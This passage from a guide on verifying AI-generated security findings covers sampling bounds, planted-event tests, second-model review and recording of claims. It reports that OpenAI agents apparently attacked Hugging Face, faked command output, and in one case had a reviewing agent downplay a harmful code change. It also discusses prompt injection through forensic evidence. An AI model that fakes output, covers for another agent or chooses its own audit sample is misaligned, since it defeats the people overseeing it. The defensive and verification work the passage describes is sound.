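If a share *p* of all the labels is wrong, one randomly chosen label is right with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all 60 are right is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The analyst then finds the error rate at which a sample with no errors would turn up only one time in 20:

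(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is 4.9%, because if more of the labels were wrong, fewer than one random sample in 20 would contain no errors. But 4.9% of 17,000 labels is about 830, so a sample with no errors is compatible with hundreds of wrong labels overall.

| Labels checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong labels this allows among 17,000 |
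|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 1,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 830 |
| 150 | 2.0% | About 340 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 170 |

Dividing 3 by the number of labels checked gives nearly the same percentages. The total number of labels hardly affects the percentage, so finding no errors in 60 labels from 17 million would also give a bound of 4.9%, or about 830,000 errors. If one of the 60 labels is wrong, the bound rises to about 7.7%, or 1,300 of the 17,000.

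The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If reviewers miss half of the wrong labels they check, the error rate could be as high as 9.7% even when all 60 labels look correct. Missed errors are a realistic worry, since Das and colleagues' two rounds of assessment disagreed on about a fifth of their claims.

The analyst should also draw events individually rather than in clusters. Hugging Face sorted its 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, averaging 2.8 actions each. If an agent labels a whole cluster at once, the labels in that cluster will tend to be right or wrong together. The analyst would therefore learn less from checking three actions in each of 20 clusters than from checking 60 actions drawn separately.

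A sample of the whole log can also leave one part of it almost unchecked. According to noze, 1,130 of the actions took place on 13 July, the last day. A random sample of 60 would include about four of them, and even if all four were labeled correctly, the error rate for that day could still be as high as 53%. A team that needs to know the error rate for that day should draw a separate sample from it.

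### Why the model must not choose the sample

The bound holds only if every label had the same chance of selection. Suppose 2,000 of the 17,000 events involve encoded commands, and the AI gets half of those wrong and everything else right. That makes 1,000 errors, or 5.9%. A random sample of 60 has a 97% chance of containing at least one error. If the AI instead chooses 60 clear examples from the other 15,000 events, the analyst will find no errors, and the calculation will give the same 4.9% bound, which is below the true error rate.

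If an analyst asks a model for representative examples to check, it will probably offer the ones it can explain well, even if it isn't hiding anything. Those are also the ones it is most likely to have got right. Asking it for 60 random numbers to select the sample is not much better, because it may pick familiar numbers more often.

The analyst can avoid the problem by numbering all the events and using a short program to draw 60 numbers. The program needs a seed, a starting value that makes it draw the same numbers every time. If the analyst saves the seed and the list before anyone looks at the labels, a colleague can repeat the draw, and the analyst can't quietly replace an event that is tedious to check.

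Wijk and colleagues had too little time to work this way throughout. They read some randomly chosen passages, but an analysis agent usually chose which parts of the transcripts they read. They also estimate that over 90% of about 18.8 million other entries in the message board's storage relate to cheating, based on a random sample that Sol selected. The estimate may be sound if Sol ran a program to draw the sample, but if Sol picked the entries itself, the sample provides little evidence about the rest.

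Sampling also does little to verify a claim on which a lot depends. A random sample of 60 events from 17,000 has a 0.35% chance of including any particular event. If one wrong label would lead a team to leave a stolen password active, someone has to check every label of that kind. Hugging Face reported one such check of its own software, finding that its published packages matched their expected digests, or hashes, which a program can compare for every package. A match can show that nobody altered the packages, but Dubach points out that the attacker could still have had write access.

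### Twenty exact timestamps

The METR and Redwood investigation also shows that a very large test can be less informative than it looks. OpenAI's transcripts included approximate start and end times but not the times of the actions in between. Wijk and colleagues needed the missing times to put events in order, so an analysis agent wrote a program to estimate them.

The program looked for places where an agent had seen the real time, for example after running a command that prints the date. It then spaced the steps between two such places evenly in time. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 110, the program would put step 105 at 14:05, even if one slow command had taken most of the ten minutes.

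To test the program, the researchers removed known times one by one and compared each with the program's estimate. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off.

However, known times tend to occur close together, so a removed time usually had others nearby to guide the estimate. The test is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without known times or at the beginning and end of a transcript, and adding another 100,000 cases of the same kind would not have helped.

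The researchers then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the program had read directly from a transcript were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten it had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes. This is a better test because the exact times came from a separate source, but ten estimates are very few. Even if the researchers chose them at random, finding no serious errors in ten estimates is consistent with a serious error rate of up to 26%.

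Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the estimated times are fairly accurate but that some may be off by hours. An analyst could use them to identify the day an event happened, but not to determine which of two agents acted first if the estimates were a minute apart.

### Why checking findings can't reveal omissions

If an analyst samples only the findings an AI reported, a perfect result means that those findings are right, but the AI may still have missed most of the attack.

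noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline contains a clear example. The attacker had encoded much of its traffic, and a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets. After the investigators worked out the encoding, they recovered four times as many. Someone who checked each secret from the first scan might have found them all to be genuine, and the company would still have left three-quarters of the secrets off its list.

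Broad searches by a model can fail in the same way. Wijk and colleagues' first search for deception missed cases where agents had faked the output of a command. They found some during follow-up work and added a search specifically for faked output, which led to at least 96 cases.

Sampling the source records instead of the findings can expose omissions if a person reads each sampled record and decides whether it should have led to a finding. But this works badly for rare events. If only 20 of 17,000 records matter, a random sample of 60 will include none of them about 93% of the time.

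### Tracing 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues discovered a large gap in their transcripts by checking them against a message board. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They then drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the author for only three of those.

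OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15, so the first search had missed half of those it could have found. OpenAI also repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. By either measure, the researchers lacked most of the relevant transcripts, and they could not have discovered this by reading the 285 more carefully.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first set. This time it included every transcript from the period that matched a simple text search for the message board. The researchers drew another 100 messages and repeated the test.

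| Result for the message | Messages |
|---|---|
| The agent found the exact action that wrote it | 93 |
| The likely author's transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| The author wrote it during a period lost in a restart | 2 |
| The agent found a likely author but no matching action | 1 |
| A likely author's script sent it at an unknown moment | 1 |
| The agent found no author | 1 |

These numbers add up to 101, not 100. The text of the appendix gives 93 messages with an exact action and six more with only an author, which leaves one of the 100 without an author. The table probably counts one of the three late messages twice, because a background script sent it and it also fits the row about scripts. The error barely changes the result, but anyone can find it by adding up the column.

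Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. One of the 100 messages sampled was untraced, so up to 4.7% of the activity could be missing. The sample alone therefore supports "at least 95%" but not much more. They estimate that the transcripts capture only a little over 90% of the activity because many have gaps.

An AI agent also did the tracing, with instructions to try again creatively if it failed. This may have led it to accept some weak matches, although a person can look up each of the 93 exact actions. The test also can't detect anything missing from both the message board and the transcripts. The agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, but the researchers believe only a small minority of the relevant messages were sent that way.

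### Planted events and independent searches

Most security teams don't have two such data sets, but they can create a test. An analyst adds records of known events to a copy of the log, runs the AI on it in the usual way and counts how many of the added events appear in its report. For the invented incident, the analyst might add 20 groups of regular connections, spread over the day, to a copy of the Zeek log. Some would have jitter, and others a gap like the one between 02:04 and 02:09.

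If the AI finds 16 of the 20 planted events, its measured miss rate is 20%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. If it finds all 20, the true miss rate for events like these could still be as high as 14%. The pattern of misses can also reveal the cause. If the AI finds every planted event before noon and none after it, it probably received only the first half of the log.

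The analyst should add the planted events to the raw data before any software converts or shortens it, so that the test covers that software as well as the model. The events also have to look ordinary, because a model may dismiss a connection involving a reserved address such as 203.0.113.50 as a test. The analyst should keep the list of planted events where the AI can't read it, and delete the altered copy of the data afterwards so that nobody mistakes an invented event for a real one.

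The main weakness of this method is that people can plant only what they think of. Planting twenty regular beacons tests how well an AI finds regular beacons, but it doesn't show whether the AI would find an attacker who uses some other channel.

An independent search has a better chance of finding something unexpected. Somebody who hasn't read the AI's report searches the same evidence by another method, then compares the results with the report. In the invented incident, a colleague could list every machine that received the phishing mail and every machine that contacted 203.0.113.50, then check whether they all appear in the AI's report.

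Two such lists also give a rough estimate of what both searches missed. Suppose the AI finds 40 relevant records and a colleague finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The AI found 24 of the colleague's 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the relevant records, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are still missing. This assumes the two searches miss records independently. If some records are hard for both to find, the real number of missing records is higher.

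After the Hugging Face attack, an outside group did a search of this kind using only public data. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (September 2026) describes how the group found a few short web links that contained pieces of code, with each link leading to the next. The group collected more links from the same service and decoded over 80,000 pieces of attack code.

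Hugging Face told the group that it hadn't known about this list of links, but that the code duplicated what it already had. This is fairly good evidence that the company had collected this kind of material thoroughly, but it depends on Hugging Face's own comparison and covers only what the agents left on one public service.

A search cannot find records that were not kept. Hugging Face retrieved only "some of the agent logs", in a phrase Schneier quotes, so an AI could read all 17,613 recovered actions correctly and still give an incomplete account of the attack.

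### A second model as the checker

A second model can read all 17,000 events, which no person can do in the time available. It may also catch the first model's mistakes, since different models usually raised different false alarms in Anand and colleagues' tests. It can also judge interpretations, which a program can't easily do. In Sanayei and colleagues' system, judging interpretations accounted for the whole benefit of the claim checks.

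Checking one model's claims with a second model helps less when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model makes 100 wrong claims, and the second would normally catch 90% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, 10 wrong claims remain. If the second model shares half of the first one's mistakes, it will accept those 50 and miss 5 of the other 50, which leaves 55. An analyst can't tell from the second model's approval which case applies.

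The evidence suggests that shared mistakes are common enough to matter. When Wijk and colleagues had a second analysis agent review the misleading summary of the harmful code change, the second agent made the problem worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, since other agents had approved the change. The reviewer had evidently seen the first assessment, and both agents were probably running on the same model, so their conclusions were unlikely to be independent.

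A model from a different company is likely to help, but it doesn't remove the problem. The two models in Yun and colleagues' study came from different companies, yet they sometimes gave the same unsupported answer. An analyst who relied on their agreement would have recorded those answers as confirmed.

Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that evidence may also contain altered records or text that misleads the model. A second model that reads the same evidence may be just as easy to mislead. Breitinger and colleagues note that AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, uses fixed checks instead of a model judge for this reason. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which model judges wrongly assessed how unsafe an agent's behaviour was.

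The second model should therefore receive the question and the source records without the first model's answer. It should cite a record for every objection so that a program or a person can resolve it. Disagreements are a good place to start checking, because at least one of the models must be wrong or lack evidence. Claims the models agree on still need the same checks they would have needed without the second model, and the analyst should include them in the random sample.

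## Deciding what to verify before acting and how to record it

During a live attack, a responder often has to decide within minutes whether to act on a claim. Checking everything first gives the attacker time, but acting on a false claim can do more damage than a short delay. A team therefore needs a rule for which checks come before an action and which can wait.

### Weighing a check against a delay

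Four things matter: the harm the action would do if the claim were false, the harm of waiting if it were true, whether anyone can undo the action, and how long the check takes. Suppose the claim has a probability *p* of being false, and acting on a false claim would do harm *H*. If the claim is true, each minute of waiting does harm *W*. If a check takes *t* minutes and gives a clear answer, the responder should check first when

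*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W* × *t*

Reversibility is part of *H*. A block that an administrator can lift in one minute does little harm, provided somebody notices the mistake.

For example, a responder might think there is a 20% chance that a claim is false. Isolating the server by mistake would cost $60,000, and checking the claim takes five minutes. Isolating the server immediately has an expected cost of 0.2 × $60,000, or $12,000. Delay is harmful only if the claim is true, so if each minute of delay costs $1,000, checking first has an expected cost of 0.8 × $1,000 × 5, or $4,000, and the responder should check first. If the attacker is copying customer data and each minute costs $5,000, the expected cost of checking first rises to $20,000, and the responder should isolate the server first and check afterwards.

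The 20% chance of error is a guess, but the responder rarely needs a precise value. If delay costs $1,000 a minute, checking first is right whenever the chance of error is above about 8%. At $5,000 a minute, the threshold is about 29%. If there are several checks to choose from, the one with the highest *p* × *H* ÷ *t* prevents the most expected harm per minute.

EC-Council's *Incident Response Template AI Aware IR Framework* (2026) has responders rate confidence, potential impact, speed of progression and reversibility as low, medium or high before they choose to monitor, investigate further or contain. The effort a check takes is worth adding to these factors, since a one-minute search is nearly always justified. The responder, not the model, should set the confidence rating.

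### Four actions in the invented incident

The table applies the rule to four actions that a responder might take after reading the AI's summary.

| Action | What it rests on | Harm if that is false | Harm of waiting | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 203.0.113.50 | "Every 78 seconds" | Small, unless a business partner uses the address | The program may receive more instructions | Yes, in minutes |
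| Isolate the login server | The quoted log line and the forty failed logins | Everyone who needs the server loses it | High if the attacker has got in | Yes, but not the lost working time |
| Reset every password | The same two claims | Every employee loses time | High if the attacker has working passwords | No |
| Notify a regulator | The times, the count and the belief that an attacker got in | A false statement on file | A missed legal deadline | No, but the company can amend it |

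The responder can block the address almost at once, after a quick search for anything else on the network that uses it, because the connections are real even though the interval is wrong. The responder can check the interval later, before searching for other machines with the same pattern.

Responders should run two searches before isolating the server, one for the quoted line and one for successful logins from its source address. The first search shows that the password guesses came from 203.0.113.5 and that the server has no admin account. If the second finds nothing, the failed logins alone are a poor reason to take the server offline.

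Resetting every password needs the most caution. At ten minutes per person, it would take a company of 2,000 people 333 hours, while searching for successful logins takes a few minutes. If the search finds one, the responder should reset that account's password immediately and then look for others. A mass reset may also alert an attacker whom the team wants to watch.

### Response and forensics tolerate different risks

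How much checking a claim needs also depends on its use. In 2026, SANS released two frameworks for using AI, one for incident response and one for digital forensics, which examines devices and files for evidence that may end up in court. In The Hacker News' *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (2026), SANS explains that responders have more latitude because the organisation needs to know quickly what happened and nobody scrutinises every byte. Forensic examiners have to validate every source file, so many expect AI to add work. In both frameworks, a person has the final say at every phase.

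The forensic framework divides an examination into six phases and rates each one "AI recommended", "AI optional" or "AI never", according to Sleuth Kit Labs' *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks*. Triage is rated "recommended" and validation is rated "never". The lead author, Heather Barnhart, defends the rating for validation in Digital Forensics Now's *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* (2026). She doesn't accept agreement between several models as validation, because three commercial forensic tools can also agree and be wrong.

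Barnhart's example is a note from a fire investigation. Its creation date was eight months before the fire, and investigators took its text as evidence of planning. Barnhart made a test note of her own and concluded that the date did not prove when someone wrote the text, because the note could have started as a grocery list and been edited later. Any tool that displayed the date next to the text would have misled the reader, even though the data was genuine.

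Barnhart also gives her opinion that AI should not be used in forensics where nobody can undo the result. This is stricter than the rule above, which would allow an irreversible action if waiting were dangerous enough. She says the incident-response framework came out "lighter and friendlier".

Sleuth Kit Labs, which makes forensic software, argues that examiners need to know more than the phase in which AI was used to decide what to check. Triage, for example, can include reading an unknown file format, looking up an address and scoring a file's relevance, and each can go wrong in a different way. In one case, Claude misread a set of drone data until the team gave it more data. An examiner who knew only that AI had helped with "triage" would not know to check whether it had read the data correctly.

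### What NIST and SWGDE add

The SANS Institute based its response framework on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and its forensic framework on guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes standards for forensic examiners. Both sets of guidance contain useful requirements for checking findings, but neither gives a procedure for checking findings from a language model.

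| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves open about AI output |
|---|---|---|
| SANS | Human validation at the source, with the model's exact version on record | What to disclose, and whether anyone can validate a language model as a tool |
| NIST | A first review to verify that an incident occurred, then an estimate of its severity | Whether an AI verdict counts as confirmation |
| SWGDE | Notes made during the examination, tested tools and findings that others can replicate | What replication means if a model answers differently each time |

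Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) set out NIST's current recommendations in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that detailed procedures now change too often for a single fixed publication. They recommend that detection technologies automatically report incidents "that they have confirmed", but they don't define "confirmed", so a team that connects an AI agent to its alerts has to decide whether the agent can confirm anything on its own.

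Their view of evidence partly supports SANS's distinction. Most malware incidents never lead to a prosecution, so a team may not need formal chain-of-custody records, which document everyone who handled the evidence. It should still preserve the data and record where it came from. Nelson and colleagues also want responders to look for signs of the attacker on other likely targets, where the incident could otherwise continue unnoticed. In the invented incident, responders would search beyond 10.0.4.17 even after every claim about it had passed its check.

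NIST is considering updates for AI. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, discusses AI as the target of an attack and as a tool for deception, rather than the problem of a defender's AI misreading a log. ComplexDiscovery's *NIST wants comment on AI-drafted CSF profiles* covers an August 2026 draft on using AI to describe an organisation's security from its policies and interviews, and doesn't deal with incident findings either.

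SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Examinations* (version 2.0, July 2025) warns that automated tools may not interpret all the relevant data, and recommends manual analysis of what they miss. SWGDE's list of published documents, with entries up to July 2026, includes only one title about AI, a 2021 overview of trends in video analysis. The existing rules still help with AI-generated findings. If a colleague can reproduce a finding with a saved query, it hardly matters that the model might word its answer differently another time.

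### A record for one claim

A verification record lets a colleague repeat a check without asking the person who did it. This invented example covers the fourth statement in the summary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | C4: "Forty logins failed" |
| Source records | The login server's saved log, its SHA-256 hash and the numbers of the 40 matching lines |
| Query | The command below, run on the whole file |
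| Model and version | Example-LM 3.2, with the prompt and the full answer |
| Checker | A second analyst, who had not seen the AI's number |
| Result | 72 rejected passwords on 32 connections |
| Remaining uncertainty | No notice of discarded messages, but an intruder could have deleted lines |
| Status | Corrected |

```
awk '/sshd/ && /Failed password for/ {
  if (match($0, /repeated [0-9]+ times/)) {
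    split(substr($0, RSTART, RLENGTH), part, " ")
    total += part[2]
  } else total++
} END {print total}' auth.log
```

The command uses the same counting rule as the earlier recount and includes the repeat lines. The claim's original wording has to stay in the record so that people who saw "forty" can find out how it was corrected.

Every claim starts as unverified. It becomes verified if the records support its wording, and corrected if they support a different version. If they support no version, the analyst withdraws it. Suppose a responder wrote that one attacker was behind both the outbound connections and the password guessing. That claim depended on the extra zero in the quoted address, so the analyst should withdraw it unless other evidence supports it, although the two events may still be connected.

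According to SANS, recording the product's name is enough when AI is built into a forensic tool, but examiners who use a general-purpose model should record its exact version. The SANS author in The Hacker News testified two years after one investigation, when the available technology had improved a great deal. If an examiner has no record of which tools were available at the time of the investigation, a lawyer could ask why they hadn't used a better one. Barnhart would also save the prompt that produced the result and let each laboratory decide whether to disclose earlier failed attempts.

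### How an unverified claim becomes a fact

Suppose an analyst writes in a ticket, "AI summary gives 40 failed logins, not checked." The night shift shortens this to "40 failed logins" in its handover note, and a manager copies the number into a customer update. The next day, someone asks a model to summarise the case. The model reads all three documents and reports that several sources confirm 40 failed logins, although all three took the number from the same unchecked AI summary.

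Each writer in this chain only has to leave out a few words, not lie or make a new mistake. ENISA's summary omitted the limits on KnowBe4's phishing statistic in much the same way.

Keeping the status attached to the claim prevents some of this. The handover note can cite "C4, unverified" and link to the record instead of copying the number. Sleuth Kit Labs puts "[AI]" in front of AI-generated data in Cyber Triage, which shows where the data came from, but the label can disappear when someone copies the text. Lemon (2026), in *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response*, describes a SANS workshop in which a person approves or rejects each finding before it enters the case. This catches errors earlier, but each approval should link to a completed check, because without one it is another unsupported statement.

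When a check fails, the analyst has to correct the copies and also review anything people did because of them.

| Where the claim went | What to correct |
|---|---|
| Tickets, chats and handover notes | Add the correction next to the old statement, with the claim's number |
| SIEM rules and block lists | Recalculate the 30-failure threshold, and add 203.0.113.5 to the block list |
| Accounts and machines | Reverse any lock or isolation that no other evidence justifies |
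| Stored AI summaries and project files | Remove or replace the old text so that a model doesn't reuse it |
| Reports already sent | Send an amended version to everyone who received the original |

To find the copies, the analyst can search for the claim's number, then for "40", "forty" and the wrong address. Searching for the number alone would miss copies that people retyped. After correcting the copies, the analyst should search again, because somebody may have copied the old version before it was corrected.

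SWGDE's *Requirements for Report Writing in Digital and Multimedia Forensics* (version 1.0, 2018) requires any change to an issued report to be made in a new report that identifies and explains the change and refers to the original. If a company instead replaces a file on its website without saying so, people who read the earlier version still have the wrong number and no reason to check for a correction.

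### Filing before the facts are settled

Some legal deadlines arrive before an investigation can finish. Two European laws therefore let an organisation report in stages. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers significant incidents at organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services.

| Filing | Deadline | What it can contain |
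|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries |
| NIS2 notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any available indicators of compromise |
| NIS2 final report | One month after the notification | A detailed account, including the likely cause |
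| GDPR notification | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Approximate numbers where possible, with missing information to follow in phases |

If a company covered by both laws becomes aware of a reportable incident at 09:00 on a Monday, the early warning is due by 09:00 on Tuesday and both 72-hour filings by 09:00 on Thursday. The GDPR filing is unnecessary if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. Nelson and colleagues note that notification laws change frequently. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, so a team should look up the rule in force.

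The team should spend the available hours on the facts that decide whether it has to report, such as whether anyone logged in successfully or reached personal data. It can check the exact beacon interval later. In the invented incident, an early filing could state that the server rejected at least 72 passwords and that the team is still checking for successful logins. If the team hadn't finished the count, the filing could leave it out.

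The company should check indicators of compromise sooner, because a regulator may pass them on to other organisations. If the company reported 203.0.113.50 as the source of the password guessing, others would search their login records for the wrong address. An amendment should give the old value, the new value and the reason for the change, and the company should send it to anyone else who received the indicator.

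The team still has to be honest in a provisional filing about what it knows. It can write "We believe the mail arrived 80 seconds before the first connection, but have not confirmed the gateway's clock," but it should not copy "five hours" from an AI summary without saying that the figure hasn't been checked.

### Recomputing before seeing the answer

A reviewer should work out the result before seeing the AI's answer, because of automation bias and because a wrong answer can make an incomplete check look finished. In the failed-login example, a reviewer who knows that the AI reported 40 might search for "Failed password", get 40 lines and stop. Without that number, the reviewer has less reason to stop there and may notice the repeat lines.

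The procedure is simple:

1. A colleague gives the reviewer the question, the saved log and the counting rule.
2. The reviewer writes down the query and the result.
3. The reviewer then opens the AI's answer and compares the two.
4. If they differ, both analysts return to the source records to find out why.

A question used to check a finding should not repeat details that may be wrong. If the AI reported 203.0.113.50 by mistake, asking "How many logins from 203.0.113.50 failed?" gives the reviewer the wrong address before the check begins. It is better to ask "How many passwords did this server reject, and from which addresses?"

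Barnhart worries that AI can bias an examiner by repeatedly presenting the same explanation. Her interviewer adds that AI reverses the usual order of work, because the report comes first and the examiner then tries to validate it. The experimental evidence for having analysts write down their own verdict before seeing the AI's is indirect. Bono's trial, for example, didn't test whether doing this would have protected the analysts.

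If a small team has no second analyst, one person can still write the query and record the result before opening the AI's summary, but may misunderstand the question both times. Barnhart calls a one-person laboratory a "nightmare" for this reason, and suggests that such an examiner use AI for everyday tasks but not for forensic work.

### Does checking use up the time AI saves?

Checking an AI's work sometimes takes as long as doing the work without it. Suppose a draft report saves an analyst 60 minutes and contains 30 claims that take four minutes each to check. Checking them all takes 120 minutes, so the team loses an hour. If only six claims support urgent actions, checking just those takes 24 minutes, and the team still saves 36 minutes. The analyst can't present the other 24 claims as established facts in the final report, because they remain unverified.

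The available measurements don't show how much time AI saves once people check its findings. The speed-up in Bono's trial came mostly from looking at fewer emails, so a team that reviewed every email marked safe would lose much of it. Cisco Talos expected faster drafting and Hugging Face reported faster analysis, but neither said how long people need to check an incident's facts against the logs.

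The one measured cost for automatic checks comes from Sanayei and colleagues, who saved 40% by switching off their system's claim checks. The checks had therefore added two-thirds to the cost of everything else the system did. That system grades AI assistants, so the figure can't be used to predict how many minutes a security analyst needs for checking.

The objection is strongest in forensics, where an examiner has to validate everything that enters the report. Barnhart accepts this, and advises against using AI if it slows the team down and creates more work for its senior examiner. The objection is weaker in incident response, where a wrong lead may waste only a few minutes and the actions with serious consequences depend on a small number of claims. Fixed queries also save time when reused. Writing the command that counts failed logins may take 20 minutes, but running it on the next server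 takes seconds.

A team can measure how long verification takes by adding the start and end time of each check to the verification record. After a few incidents, it can compare the total with the time the AI saved and see which kinds of claim most often needed correction.
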